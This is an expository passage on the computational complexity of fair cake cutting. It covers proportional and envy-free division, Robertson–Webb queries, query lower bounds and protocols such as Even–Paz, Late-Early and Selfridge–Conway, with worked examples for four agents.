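# The computational complexity of fair cake cutting: which proportional and envy-free divisions can be found efficiently

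## The problem, the fairness guarantees and the measures of difficulty

Fair cake cutting is the problem of dividing one divisible resource among several people who value its parts differently. The cake can stand for resources such as land and time (Procaccia, 2016, *Cake Cutting Algorithms*) or mineral deposits, fossil fuels and clean water (Brânzei and Nisan, 2017, *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*). The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus came up with the problem while in hiding during the Second World War and published it in 1948. Ten years later, in a book of mathematical puzzles, Gamow and Stern asked whether any number of people can divide a cake so that nobody would rather have someone else's piece, a stronger requirement than a fair share.

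The amount of work needed to find a fair division depends on the fairness guarantee, the number of people, whether each person must receive one unbroken piece, and how the algorithm gets information about their preferences. Changing just one of these can make an easy problem impossible to solve.

### The cake and its value to each agent

Mathematicians represent the cake by the interval [0, 1] and write n for the number of agents, who may be people, firms or users of a shared computer. Each agent i has a valuation $v_i$, which assigns a non-negative number to every piece of cake and 1 to the whole cake. Setting the whole cake's value to 1 is harmless because multiplying all of an agent's values by the same positive constant leaves her comparisons between pieces unchanged, as Aziz notes in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026). However, the values can't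 be used to tell who enjoys cake more. If a piece is worth 0.4 to Alice, this means only that she values it at 40 percent of what the whole cake is worth to her.

Unless stated otherwise, valuations are additive, so the values of disjoint pieces add up. This rules out some realistic preferences. An astronomer who needs an uninterrupted hour on a telescope gets nothing from two separate half-hours, so her valuation is not additive. It is still monotone, which means that a larger piece is never worth less to her than a smaller piece inside it.

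Valuations are also nonatomic, meaning that a single point is worth nothing. As Woeginger and Sgall remark in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, it therefore does not matter which neighbour gets the exact point where the knife cuts. Nonatomicity also means that as a knife moves to the right, the value of the cake to its left grows continuously, so there is always a place to stop where that value reaches a chosen target. Nearly every procedure relies on this property.

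It helps to picture an additive valuation as a curve over the cake, the value density $f_i$, whose height at a point shows how strongly agent i wants the cake there. The value of an interval is the area under the curve:

$$v_i(a,b)=\int_a^b f_i(x)\,dx .$$

Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia (2013), in *How to Cut a Cake Before the Party Ends*, study densities with simple shapes. A piecewise uniform density is zero on some parts of the cake and has one common height everywhere else. Their example is time on a shared backup server, where a user can fill as many hours as she gets, but only while her own computer is idle. A piecewise constant density is a step function with any number of heights. A piecewise linear density consists of straight-line segments, which may slope. Every piecewise uniform density is also piecewise constant, and every piecewise constant density is also piecewise linear. Breakpoints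 are the points where one step or segment ends and the next begins.

This example has four agents and a cake divided into four equal quarters. Each agent's value is spread evenly within each quarter. Each entry is the percentage of the cake's total value that an agent assigns to a quarter.

| Agent | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
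| Bob | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Carol | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Dan | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

Alice values the first quarter of the cake at 40 percent of the total, so her density there is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and it is 0.8 on the rest. All four densities are piecewise constant. Carol's is 1 everywhere, so it is also piecewise uniform.

### What counts as fair

An allocation among n agents gives each agent i a piece $A_i$, with no overlaps. It is proportional if every agent values her own piece at 1/n of the cake or more, so that $v_i(A_i)\ge 1/n$ for all i. This is a weak requirement because it ignores what the others receive. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of an agent who values her own piece at 7/18 and the other two at 1/18 and 10/18. She has more than a third of the cake but would still prefer the last piece.

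An allocation is envy-free if nobody wants to swap:

$$v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j)\quad\text{for all agents } i,j .$$

An envy-free allocation of the whole cake is also proportional. Each agent's values for the n pieces add up to 1, so the piece she likes best is worth at least 1/n to her. If she envies nobody, her own piece is worth as much to her as that one. For two agents the converse also holds, because an agent who values her own piece at 1/2 or more values the other at 1/2 or less, so she feels no envy.

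The whole cake must be allocated because, as Brânzei and Nisan point out, throwing it all away is envy-free. Much of the difficulty lies in allocating the last small pieces without creating envy.

It is often useful to tolerate a little envy. Fix a number ε > 0. An allocation is ε-envy-free when nobody's envy exceeds ε, so that the difference $v_i(A_j)-v_i(A_i)$ is at most ε for every pair of agents i and j. The averaging argument still works, and it gives each agent at least

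$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ \frac1n-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\varepsilon .$$

ε is a fraction of the whole cake, not of anyone's share. An ε of 0.05 looks strict for four agents, but with 100 agents a fair share is about 0.01, so the same ε would permit a division in which one agent gets nothing and the other 99 get roughly equal slices.

If Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan get the quarters of the example cake from left to right, they value their own pieces at 40, 40, 25 and 60 percent of the cake. The division is envy-free because nobody values another piece more than their own, though Bob values the third quarter equally. Moving the last cut to the middle of the last quarter enlarges Carol's piece and halves Dan's. Alice and Bob still have 40 percent, Carol has 37.5 and Dan has 30, so everyone is above 25 and the division is still proportional. But Dan values Carol's enlarged piece at 20 + 30 = 50 percent, 20 points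 more than his own, and Bob values it 5 points more than his own. The division is therefore ε-envy-free for ε = 0.2 but for no smaller ε.

### One interval or many

Both of those divisions give each agent a connected piece, meaning a single interval. Some authors call such a piece "contiguous". A connected division of the whole cake among n agents consists of n − 1 cuts and an assignment of the intervals to the agents. With four agents, there are three cuts and 24 possible assignments.

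The alternative is to allow arbitrary pieces, meaning finite unions of intervals. An agent may then end up with slivers from all over the cake, which matters for some resources but not for others, such as a liquid. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected $\varepsilon$-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives the example of a shared facility whose users may need one uninterrupted period of access. Scattered strips of land are also inconvenient. A connected piece is a special case of an arbitrary one, so any method that finds connected envy-free divisions also solves the problem with arbitrary pieces, and requiring connected pieces can't make the search easier.

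### Robertson–Webb queries

Anyone who can see the table above can find the first division in a few seconds. Finding it is harder when nobody has the table and a mediator has to ask the agents what they like.

Jack Robertson and William Webb, in a 1998 book on cake cutting, proposed a format for the questions, and Woeginger and Sgall later turned it into the formal model that the field now uses. A Robertson–Webb query is a question to one agent, and it takes one of two forms:

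- An evaluation query, Eval(i, x, y), asks agent i what the interval from x to y is worth to her.
- A cut query, Cut(i, x, w), asks agent i for a point y such that the interval from x to y is worth exactly w to her.

The best-known procedure, cut-and-choose, needs one query of each kind. One agent cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and the other takes the piece he prefers. Suppose that Alice and Bob from the example share the cake. Cut(Alice, 0, 1/2) returns 3/8, because she values the first quarter at 0.40 and half of the second quarter at 0.10. Eval(Bob, 0, 3/8) returns 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Bob therefore takes the right-hand piece, which he values at 0.70, and Alice keeps the left one, which she values at 0.50. If Bob cuts instead, he cuts at 1/2, and Alice takes the left half, which she values at 0.60. By their own valuations, the cutter always gets exactly half of the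 cake and the chooser gets at least half, so neither envies the other.

Woeginger and Sgall justify forbidding all other questions by describing a procedure they call cheating. Each agent makes a single cut whose position encodes, in its digits, all the points at which she would divide the cake into n equal parts. This is possible because the digits of any finite list of real numbers can be interleaved into one real number. The mediator decodes the n positions, runs a known proportional procedure on paper, and tells the agents where to make the n − 1 cuts that divide the cake. The procedure uses only 2n − 1 cuts, but the result is of no interest. Cut queries rule it out because an agent can answer only with the point where a stated interval reaches a stated value.

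Hollender and Rubinstein observe in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (2023) that without cut queries, evaluation queries are not enough to find a fair division even for two agents, if there is no limit on how high a density may rise. Suppose that both agents have the same valuation, with all the value in a tiny stretch of the cake. However many evaluations the mediator has made, the value may all lie between two neighbouring points that he has asked about, and he cannot tell where between them to cut.

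The model assumes that agents answer honestly. Woeginger and Sgall argue that this loses little. As long as an agent's answers fit some valuation, the protocol gives her a fair share according to that valuation, and if it isn't her true one, she lied and has no right to complain. An honest agent gets a fair share whatever the others do. An agent may still gain by lying, however. If Alice is the cutter and knows Bob's values, she can cut just to the left of 1/2. Bob then slightly prefers the right-hand piece, and Alice gets the left-hand one, which is worth nearly 60 percent to her instead of the 50 she would get by being honest.

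Papers differ over details of the model, such as which point an agent must name when several are correct, or whether a mediator may evaluate an interval whose ends are not earlier cuts. The choice of which queries to count has had more effect on the literature. Robertson and Webb wanted to keep the number of cuts down, because "you don't want to receive a pile of crumbs for your share", and did not count evaluations. Most later work counts both cuts and evaluations. *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (Arndt, Moseley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice matters, because a lower bound on the total number of queries does not settle how many cuts are necessary.

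### Queries, precision and running time

Papers on cake cutting use words like "efficient" and "hard" for largely unrelated measures of difficulty, so it is easy to mistake a statement about one for a statement about another.

The first measure of difficulty is the number of queries as a function of n, and it applies to exact divisions, where no error ε is allowed. It does not include the mediator's computation between queries. A protocol is bounded if some function of n alone limits the number of queries, whatever the agents' valuations. An unbounded protocol may still always finish, but some valuations can make it take arbitrarily many queries. Bounds are usually written in notation that ignores constant factors. O(n²) means at most some constant times n², Ω(n²) means at least some constant times n², and Θ(n²) means both.

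Aziz takes his standard for a good protocol from Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 proposed that a good algorithm is one with polynomial rather than exponential growth. With n = 50 agents and one question per second, n³ questions take about a day and a half, while 2ⁿ questions would take about 36 million years.

The second measure is the number of queries as a function of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted envy and the number of agents, n, is fixed. If the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε, halving ε doubles it, whereas if it grows like log(1/ε), halving ε adds only a fixed number of queries. When ε is one millionth, 1/ε is a million, but its base-2 logarithm is about 20. Mackenzie and Suzuki call an algorithm efficient in this setting if its query count is a polynomial in log(1/ε). The polynomial's constants may depend on n in any way, so a protocol that is efficient in this sense for four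 agents is no evidence that the problem can be solved efficiently for forty.

The third measure is running time, which applies when the valuations are given in writing and there is nobody to query. An explicit valuation is a list of breakpoints and heights. Dan's, for instance, has breakpoints at 1/2 and 3/4 and heights 2/5, 4/5 and 12/5. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its elementary steps is at most some polynomial in the length of the input, counted in symbols. These steps include all arithmetic. The algorithm has the full valuations, so, as Mackenzie and Suzuki stress, a proof that a problem takes many queries does not show that it takes a long time on written input.

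With written input, the notation for numbers also matters. A number q takes about log q digits in binary and about q symbols in unary, which works like tally marks. *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2026) considers both notations for the tolerance ε. A tolerance of one millionth takes around 20 digits in binary and a million symbols in unary, so an algorithm that needs a million steps to reach that precision counts as exponentially slow with binary input but as fast with unary input. A proof that a problem is hard even in unary is therefore a stronger result than a proof that it is hard in binary.

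The number of agents can cause similar confusion. An algorithm that needs $L^n$ steps for $n$ agents and an input of length $L$ runs in polynomial time for every fixed $n$. With four agents, for example, it needs $L^4$ steps. If $n$ is part of the input and may grow, the running time is no longer polynomial.

Computer scientists usually treat a problem as solvable in practice if it has a polynomial-time algorithm. The usual formal evidence that a problem is not solvable in practice is NP-hardness. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, whether or not they can be found quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a large jigsaw puzzle, which may take a very long time to assemble but can be checked at a glance. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms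 for every problem in NP. Nearly all researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

Some versions of cake cutting with extra conditions are NP-hard, as Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong showed in *Contiguous Cake Cutting* (2019). Such conditions can make a fair division impossible, so it may be hard even to decide whether one exists. Without them, a connected envy-free division always exists, so researchers instead measure how hard it is to find one, using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution.

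## Proportional division: about n log n queries, and a linear number of cuts

Cut-and-choose divides a cake between two agents with two queries. For more agents, the oldest method serves one agent at a time. Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster designed it in the 1940s, and Steinhaus described it in his 1948 paper. The mediator asks each agent to mark where a piece starting at the left end of the cake would be worth 1/n of the total value to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes the cake up to her mark and leaves. The others repeat this with the rest of the cake, still marking 1/n of the original total, until one agent remains and takes what is left.

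The agent who leaves has a piece worth exactly 1/n to her. The other n − 1 agents marked the same point or one further right, so each of them values her piece at 1/n or less and the rest of the cake at (n − 1)/n or more. The same reasoning works in every round, so when k agents remain, each of them values the rest of the cake at k/n or more. Arndt and colleagues call this the abundance condition, and the correctness proofs of the classical protocols all depend on it.

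The first round takes n cut queries, the second n − 1, and the last round, with two agents, takes two. The total is n(n + 1)/2 − 1, which is of order n². In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described a version in which a knife moves slowly across the cake and the first agent to call out gets the piece to the left of the knife. This version is easier to carry out in person, but it does not fit the Robertson–Webb model because an agent watching the knife in effect answers infinitely many evaluation queries.

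On the example cake, the first marks are at 0.156 for Alice, 0.25 for Carol, 0.344 for Bob and 0.563 for Dan, so Alice leaves first. Bob leaves next with the cake up to 0.383, and Carol then takes the cake up to 0.633. Each of the three values their own piece at exactly 25 percent. Dan takes the rest, which he values at about 69 percent. The mediator needs nine queries.

### Halving the cake

Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a much faster method in 1984. It divides the agents as well as the cake:

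1. The mediator asks each agent where she would cut the cake into two parts of equal value.
2. He cuts the cake at the mark that is number n/2 from the left.
3. The n/2 agents with the leftmost marks go to the left part and the others to the right part.
4. He repeats the procedure in each part until every part has only one agent.

If n is odd, he asks for marks at (n − 1)/(2n) of the value instead of half, and sends (n − 1)/2 agents to the left.

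Each agent in the left group made her mark at or to the left of the cut, so she values the left part at half of the cake or more. Likewise, each agent in the right group values the right part at half or more. In notes for an algorithms course, Shah uses this in a short proof by induction for groups whose size is a power of two. If the method guarantees each of n/2 agents at least 2/n of the part they share, and each values that part at half of the cake or more, then each gets at least 1/n of the cake.

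Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan mark the halfway points of their value at 0.375, 0.5, 0.5 and about 0.79. The second mark from the left is at 0.5, so the mediator cuts there. Bob and Carol are tied, and he sends Bob to the left with Alice and Carol to the right with Dan. Alice values the left half of the cake at 60 percent and would halve it at 0.1875. Bob values it at 50 percent and would halve it at about 0.344. The mediator cuts at 0.1875, and Alice gets the first piece. In the right half, Carol's mark is at 0.75 and Dan's at about 0.83, so the cut goes at 0.75 and Carol gets the piece to its left. Here is how much of the cake, in percent, each agent thinks each piece is worth:

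| Agent | Alice's piece | Bob's piece | Carol's piece | Dan's piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Bob | 7.5 | 42.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Carol | 18.75 | 31.25 | 25 | 25 |
| Dan | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 | 60 |

Everyone has at least 25 percent, so the division is proportional. But it isn't envy-free, because Carol would rather have Bob's piece. The method never queried her about a cut at 0.1875, which fell in a part of the cake she was no longer sharing.

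In this run the mediator had to ask what the left half was worth to Alice, and the right half to Dan, before he could ask each of them to halve it. He can avoid these evaluations by always asking for multiples of 1/n of the whole cake. The left pair then mark where the cake, measured from 0, reaches a value of 1/4, and the right pair mark where it reaches 3/4. But this moves Alice's cut to 0.156, so she gets only 25 percent and Bob gets 43.75 percent.

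This version asks each agent for one mark per round. The groups halve in size each time, so there are log₂ n rounds when n is a power of two, and the number T(n) of queries satisfies

$$T(n)=n+2\,T(n/2),\qquad T(1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T(n)=n\log_2 n .$$

Four agents need 8 queries. With 1,024 agents, Even and Paz's method takes 10,240 queries and the one-at-a-time method takes 524,799.

### Why fewer queries are not enough

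We can prove that no deterministic protocol can do much better by imagining an adversary who makes up the agents' answers as the questions come in, keeping them consistent with some set of valuations. If the adversary can always prevent the mediator from reaching a division guaranteed to be proportional until about n log n questions have been asked, then every deterministic protocol needs about that many for some valuations.

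Woeginger and Sgall gave such a strategy for protocols that must assign connected pieces. Their opponent secretly ranks the agents from 1 to n. The agents have almost the same valuations, with all the value in clusters of tiny peaks along the cake. For each i, each agent has a point where the cake to the left is worth i/n. These points all lie in cluster i, and the agents differ only in the order of their points within it. Those of agents ranked below i come first, then that of the agent ranked i, then those of agents ranked above i.

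With connected pieces, the only proportional assignment gives the i-th piece from the left to the agent ranked i. The cut between pieces i and i + 1 must fall in cluster i, no further left than the i/n-point of the agent who gets piece i and no further right than the i/n-point of the agent who gets piece i + 1. Under any other assignment, the first of these points lies to the right of the second for some i, so no cut works for both agents.

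The mediator therefore has to discover the whole ranking. When he asks an agent for her i/n-point, he learns only whether her rank is below i, equal to i or above i. An evaluation query has at most two possible answers. So d queries can produce at most $3^d$ different sequences of answers, and there are n! rankings to tell apart. In the worst case he needs at least log₃(n!) queries, which grows like n log n. For 50 agents the bound is 136 queries, while Even and Paz's method takes fewer than 300.

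The proof fails if an agent may receive more than one interval. Woeginger and Sgall point out that, on the same cakes, O(n) cuts are enough to give every agent two separate peaks, which together are worth more than 1/n.

Edmonds and Pruhs (2011), in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, removed the restriction to connected pieces by looking at the width of the pieces. The cake has length 1, so if n agents receive disjoint pieces, fewer than half of them can have pieces wider than 2/n. Each of the others needs a piece that is thin (at most 2/n wide) and rich (worth at least 1/n to that agent). They show that finding such a piece for a single agent takes on the order of log n queries.

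Their opponent constructs the agent's valuation in levels. He divides the cake into three equal parts and puts half of the value into one (the heavy part) and a quarter into each of the others (the light parts). He then divides each part in the same way until the parts are 2/n wide. A heavy part has 3/2 of the density of the interval it came from, and a light part has 3/4. When there are many levels, a thin part can be rich only if it lies in the heavy part in at least about 41 percent of the divisions. The opponent chooses which parts are heavy as the mediator asks questions. Whenever the mediator asks about a point, he makes the parts around it light at every level he has not yet fixed. Each query then reveals at most two heavy divisions on the way down to any thin part. There are log₃(n/2) levels, so the mediator needs a constant times log n queries to find a rich thin part, and must find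 one for at least half of the agents.

The same argument applies to much weaker guarantees. Even if every agent would accept a piece worth $1/n^{1.9}$, which is less than 0.02% of the cake for 100 agents, a deterministic protocol still needs on the order of n log n queries, though with a smaller constant.

### What randomness changes

Thin, rich pieces are easier to find if the mediator may choose at random. Suppose an agent divides the cake into n intervals, each worth 1/n to her. Fewer than half of them can be wider than 2/n, so an interval picked at random is thin and rich with probability above one half, and finding its ends takes only two cut queries. The opponent cannot prevent this, because he doesn't know which interval the mediator will pick. Edmonds and Pruhs, in *Balanced Allocations of Cake*, used such random choices to build a full protocol that takes O(n) queries and gives each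 agent at least a constant fraction of her fair share. Their proof extends a result about throwing balls into bins, where each ball may choose among several random bins, to the case where a bin's value can depend on the ball.

Randomised protocols still need on the order of n log n queries on average when fairness must be exact and the pieces connected, as Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026) prove in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*. The abstract states the bound for any randomised algorithm, but the theorem covers only connected pieces. They take Woeginger and Sgall's cakes and choose the hidden ranking uniformly at random. After any sequence of answers, all rankings that fit the answers remain equally likely, which they use to show that a deterministic protocol needs at least log₃(n!) queries on average. A randomised protocol is a random choice among deterministic ones,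 so its average cannot be lower. Edmonds and Pruhs had stated this result in 2011 without proving it.

For exact fairness with arbitrary pieces, the answer for randomised protocols is unknown. It lies somewhere between n and n log n.

These results assume that agents can answer precisely, but Edmonds and Pruhs doubt that an heir can value an arbitrary part of an estate to the penny. They also study cuts that may miss the requested value by a constant factor. With such cuts, the n log n lower bound applies to randomised protocols too, even if evaluations remain exact and each agent accepts far less than 1/n. In Even and Paz's method, the errors multiply over the log n rounds, so with a fixed relative error per cut the guarantee worsens as n grows. In the one-at-a-time method, only one such error affects the guarantee, however many agents there are.

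### Counting only the cuts

Even and Paz did not count evaluations, and they conjectured that no deterministic protocol guarantees a proportional division with O(n) cuts. Robertson and Webb wrote in 1998 that they "would place our money against finding a substantial improvement" on n log₂ n. The cuts in these statements are cut queries. A cut query only returns a location, as Gasarch notes, and the mediator need not cut the cake there.

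The exact minimum number of cuts is known for small numbers of agents. If evaluations are not counted, three agents need 3 cuts, four need 4 and five need 6. With only n − 1 cuts, the largest share that can be guaranteed to every agent is 1/(2n − 2), so each of four agents would be guaranteed a sixth of the cake instead of a quarter.

Two results made the conjecture look less certain than the bet suggests. The first, in Even and Paz's own paper, is a randomised protocol that makes O(n) cuts in expectation. To find the median mark, the mediator picks a random agent to mark the cake, instead of asking everyone for a mark, and asks the others on which side of her mark their own halfway points fall. Each test rules out a good part of the candidates on average, so he needs about log n marks to split n agents. Almost all the questions are now evaluations, and there are on the order of n log n of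 them.

The second is a deterministic protocol by Woeginger and Sgall that gives each agent at least (1 − ε)/n, for any fixed ε. Only 2t of the agents, where t is about 1/ε, mark the halfway point. The mediator cuts at the median of these marks, asks all n agents to evaluate the result, and uses their evaluations to split them into two groups of suitable sizes. The protocol makes at most 2t(n − 1) cuts and n²/t evaluations. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees fewer than n log₂ n cuts only when there are more than about a million agents, so the protocol is mainly of theoretical interest. But it showed that slightly relaxing exact proportionality is enough to make the number of cuts linear.

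In June 2026, Arndt and colleagues refuted the conjecture with Late-Early, a deterministic protocol that finds an exactly proportional division with O(n) cuts and O(n²) evaluations. They had set out to prove the conjecture, and they proved it for protocols that ask all their questions about one position, such as everyone's halfway point, before moving on to the next, as both classical methods do. The proof didn't extend to protocols that question one agent at length about many positions, so they tried to design one of those.

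An agent's j-th mark is the point where the cake to its left is worth j/n to her. She is early at j if her j-th mark is among the j leftmost of all the j-th marks, and late at j otherwise. Every agent is late at 0 and early at n, so for some j she is late at j and early at j + 1. The mediator can find such a j by binary search. Each step takes one cut query to locate her mark, and the other agents then evaluate the cake up to that point, which reveals its position among the j-th marks.

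Carol's second mark is at 0.5. Alice values the cake to the left of it at 60 percent, Bob at 50 percent and Dan at 20 percent. Alice and Bob have already reached half of their value there, so Carol is third, which is late at 2. Her third mark is at 0.75, where Alice and Bob have reached three quarters of their value and Dan has not. Carol is again third, which is early at 3. Because she is late at 2, two agents can share the cake to the left of 0.5, and because she is early at 3, one agent will be satisfied with the cake to the right of 0.75. After two cut queries to Carol, the mediator gives her the piece between the two marks, leaves the left half to Alice and Bob, and gives Dan the last quarter.

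This can go wrong if there is what Arndt and colleagues call an inside player, whose j-th and (j + 1)-th marks both lie between Carol's. She values the cake on the left at less than j shares and the cake on the right at less than n − j − 1 shares, so neither group can safely take her. But counting the agents on each side shows that for every inside player there is at least one outside player, whose two marks lie on either side of Carol's piece and who would do well in either group. The outside players can be used to fix the procedure, though this makes the step more complicated.

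In that step the mediator questions two agents, p and q, and looks for a j at which at least one of them is late while both are early at j + 1. Suppose that p has the later j-th mark. The mediator cuts the cake there but does not give p a piece yet. Agent q and j − 1 others go to the left, and p and everyone else go to the right. Some of those on the right may value their part at one share less than the abundance condition requires. However, p and any inside players value the strip between p's two marks at 1/n or more, and all the others on the right value the cake beyond the strip highly enough to share it among one agent fewer. Once p or an inside player takes a share from the left end, the rest meet the abundance condition again. Arndt and colleagues call this weaker requirement the subsistence condition and prove that it carries over to both parts after every cut.

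The saving in cuts comes from the search for j. The mediator looks at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on from both ends, so that splitting k agents into groups of j and k − j takes only about log min(j, k − j) cuts. The total number of cuts C(n) then satisfies

$$C(n)\ \le\ \max_{1\le j\le n-1}\bigl[\,C(j)+C(n-j)+O(\log\min(j,n-j))\,\bigr],$$

which gives C(n) = O(n). A very uneven split is cheap. An even split costs more, but there can't be many of those before the groups are small. The evaluations don't shrink in the same way, because everyone in the group has to evaluate each new mark, and if the groups lose one agent at a time this adds up to order n².

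None of this contradicts the n log n lower bound, which counts cuts and evaluations together. Late-Early makes far more queries in total than Even and Paz's method, and no deterministic protocol can improve on their total by more than a constant factor. Whether Late-Early is progress for an actual division depends on whether cuts are more burdensome than evaluations. Edmonds and Pruhs saw no reason why they should be for heirs sharing an estate, though in 2011 they asked whether O(n) cuts and O(n²) evaluations could be enough.

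The number of evaluations can probably be greatly reduced. In August 2026 Nisarg Shah announced a deterministic protocol, developed with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol, that uses a linear number of cuts and on the order of $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ evaluations for any fixed ε > 0. It remains open whether a protocol can use both O(n) cuts and O(n log n) evaluations.

### Asking for slightly more than a fair share

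Some small additions to proportionality make it impossible to achieve with a bounded number of queries. One is to let agents be entitled to unequal shares that may be irrational. If the shares are rational, such as 2/5 of the cake for one agent and 3/5 for another, the mediator can treat the first as two agents with identical tastes and the second as three, and the number of queries depends on the denominator. But Brandl and Mackenzie (2025) prove in *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* that no bound on the number of queries exists when an entitlement is irrational.

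Another variant requires pieces of equal length as well as fair value. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, show that such a division always exists with at most 2n − 2 cuts, and that some cakes require that many. But no protocol can find one on every cake with finitely many queries, even for two agents with the same valuation. Each of them needs a piece of length 1/2 worth exactly 1/2. As a window of length 1/2 slides from the left end of the cake to the right, its value must equal 1/2 at some point, but finitely many queries cannot always find that point exactly.

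Unlike a proportional division, one that gives every agent strictly more than 1/n may not exist. If all agents have the same valuation, one can get more than 1/n only if another gets less. *Fairer than Fair* (Jankó, Joó and colleagues, 2026) studies this requirement for connected pieces and gives query counts with matching lower bounds.

Mehra and Psomas (2025), in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting*, look for guarantees near envy-freeness by considering groups of agents. Their first family of conditions, CLB-k (for "complement linearly bounded"), requires that in any group of m ≤ k agents, every member thinks the group together holds at least m/n of the cake. CLB-1 is proportionality. No bounded protocol can guarantee CLB-2 for three or more agents. To see why for four agents, suppose that two have one valuation and two have another, and form two pairs with one agent of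 each kind. Both pairs must hold at least half of the cake by both valuations, so each holds exactly half by both. A bounded protocol for CLB-2 would therefore also divide a cake into two pieces that two different agents both consider exactly equal, and Robertson and Webb had shown that no bounded protocol can do this.

The second family, CHB-k (for "complement harmonically bounded"), is milder. It says that a member of a group of m agents must value the pieces of all outsiders together at no more than

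$$\frac{n-m}{n-m+1}.$$

Equivalently, she values the average outsider's piece at no more than everything her group holds together. Here too, k = 1 is proportionality. Every envy-free division of the whole cake satisfies CHB-n, because each member values her own piece alone at least as highly as any outsider's. The division of the example cake in the table above satisfies CHB-4, although Carol is envious. CHB-2 fails for Gasarch's agent with 7/18 of the cake. If she is grouped with the agent who has the 1/18 piece, the outsider has 10/18, which is more than the permitted half.

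Mehra and Psomas find CHB-n divisions with O(n⁴) queries. They add n/3 imaginary agents and use a known protocol to cut the cake into 4n/3 pieces that every agent values nearly equally. Each real agent values every piece at between 1/(2n) and 1/n. The mediator sets n of these pieces aside and joins the others into a residue. He then asks each agent how far into the residue, starting from the left, she would need to go to bring her favourite remaining piece up to 1/n. The agent who names the leftmost point takes that part of the residue along with her favourite piece and leaves, and the rest continue in the same way. Every agent ends up with at least 1/n and values everyone else's piece at 1/(2n) or more, which is enough for CHB-n.

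They also prove that even CHB-2 needs on the order of n² queries, by adapting Procaccia's 2009 proof of the same bound for envy-free division. When their paper appeared in June 2025, the best known envy-free protocol needed a number of queries given by a tower of six n's, so CHB-n was by far the strongest of these guarantees with a polynomial protocol. Gasarch reports that a protocol for full envy-freeness with O(n³) queries appeared in November 2026. It also produces CHB-n divisions, with fewer queries than the protocol designed for them.

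## Exact envy-free division with arbitrary pieces: trimming, domination and the first bounded protocol

A proportional protocol can deal with one agent at a time. Once an agent has a piece worth 1/n to her, she can leave, because dividing the rest of the cake doesn't change the value of her piece. But she may later envy another agent, because envy also depends on pieces that may not exist yet when she leaves. On the example cake, Alice leaves first with a piece she values at 25 percent, and Dan later gets a piece she values at about 29 percent. The mediator could move some of Dan's cake to Alice, but any transfer that removes one agent's envy also enlarges her piece, which could make the others envy her.

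The other difficulty is dividing the leftover cake. If two agents like the same piece best, the mediator can trim it until one of them likes another piece just as much. But the mediator must then divide the trimmings too, which can bring back envy.

### Three agents: the Selfridge–Conway protocol

Around 1960, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a way to deal with the trimming for three agents. All values in this example are percentages of the whole cake.

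1. Agent 1 cuts the cake into pieces A, B and C, which she values equally, at 33.3 each.
2. Agent 2 values them at 50, 30 and 20. He trims A until it is worth 30 to him, the same as B. Call the smaller piece A′.
3. Agent 3 values A′, B and C at 30, 25 and 35, and takes C.
4. Agent 2 chooses next, but he has to take A′ if it is still there. It is, so he takes it.
5. Agent 1 gets the last piece, B.

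Nobody is envious at this point. Agent 3 chose first. Agent 2 had two equal favourites, A′ and B, and agent 3 could take only one of them. The rule in step 4 guarantees agent 1 an untrimmed piece, which she values at least as much as any other.

The trimming is worth 12 to agent 1, 20 to agent 2 and 10 to agent 3. Running the same five steps on it could produce smaller and smaller trimmings without end. The protocol can avoid this because agent 1 won't envy agent 2 however much of the trimming he gets. She values A′ at 21.3, which is 12 less than her own piece, and she values the trimming at 12. If agent 2 received all of it, he would have the whole of A, which she values no more than B.

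That leaves the division of the trimming:

6. Agent 3 cuts the trimming into three parts that she values equally, at 3.3 each.
7. Agent 2 chooses a part first, then agent 1, and agent 3 gets the last one.

Suppose that agent 2 values the three parts at 10, 6 and 4, and agent 1 values them at 6, 4 and 2. Agent 2 takes the first part and agent 1 the second. Agent 2 envies nobody because he chose first. Agent 1 chose before agent 3, and she would not envy agent 2 whatever he took. Agent 3 thinks all the parts are equal. Each agent's values for the final pieces are as follows:

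| | Agent 1's piece | Agent 2's piece | Agent 3's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 37.3 | 27.3 | 35.3 |
| Agent 2 | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| Agent 3 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 38.3 |

If agent 3 takes A′ in step 3, she and agent 2 swap roles in steps 6 and 7. If agent 2 sees a tie for first place in step 2, he trims nothing and the protocol ends at step 5. The protocol needs at most five cuts, and Amanatidis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2018) count at most 14 queries in total in *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*.

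### Domination

Agent 1's indifference towards agent 2's share of the trimming is an example of domination, the idea behind all the protocols in this section. Suppose that the mediator has allocated part of the cake without envy, that agent i has the piece $X_i$, and that R is the residue. Agent i dominates agent j when her own piece is worth at least as much to her as j's piece and the whole residue together:

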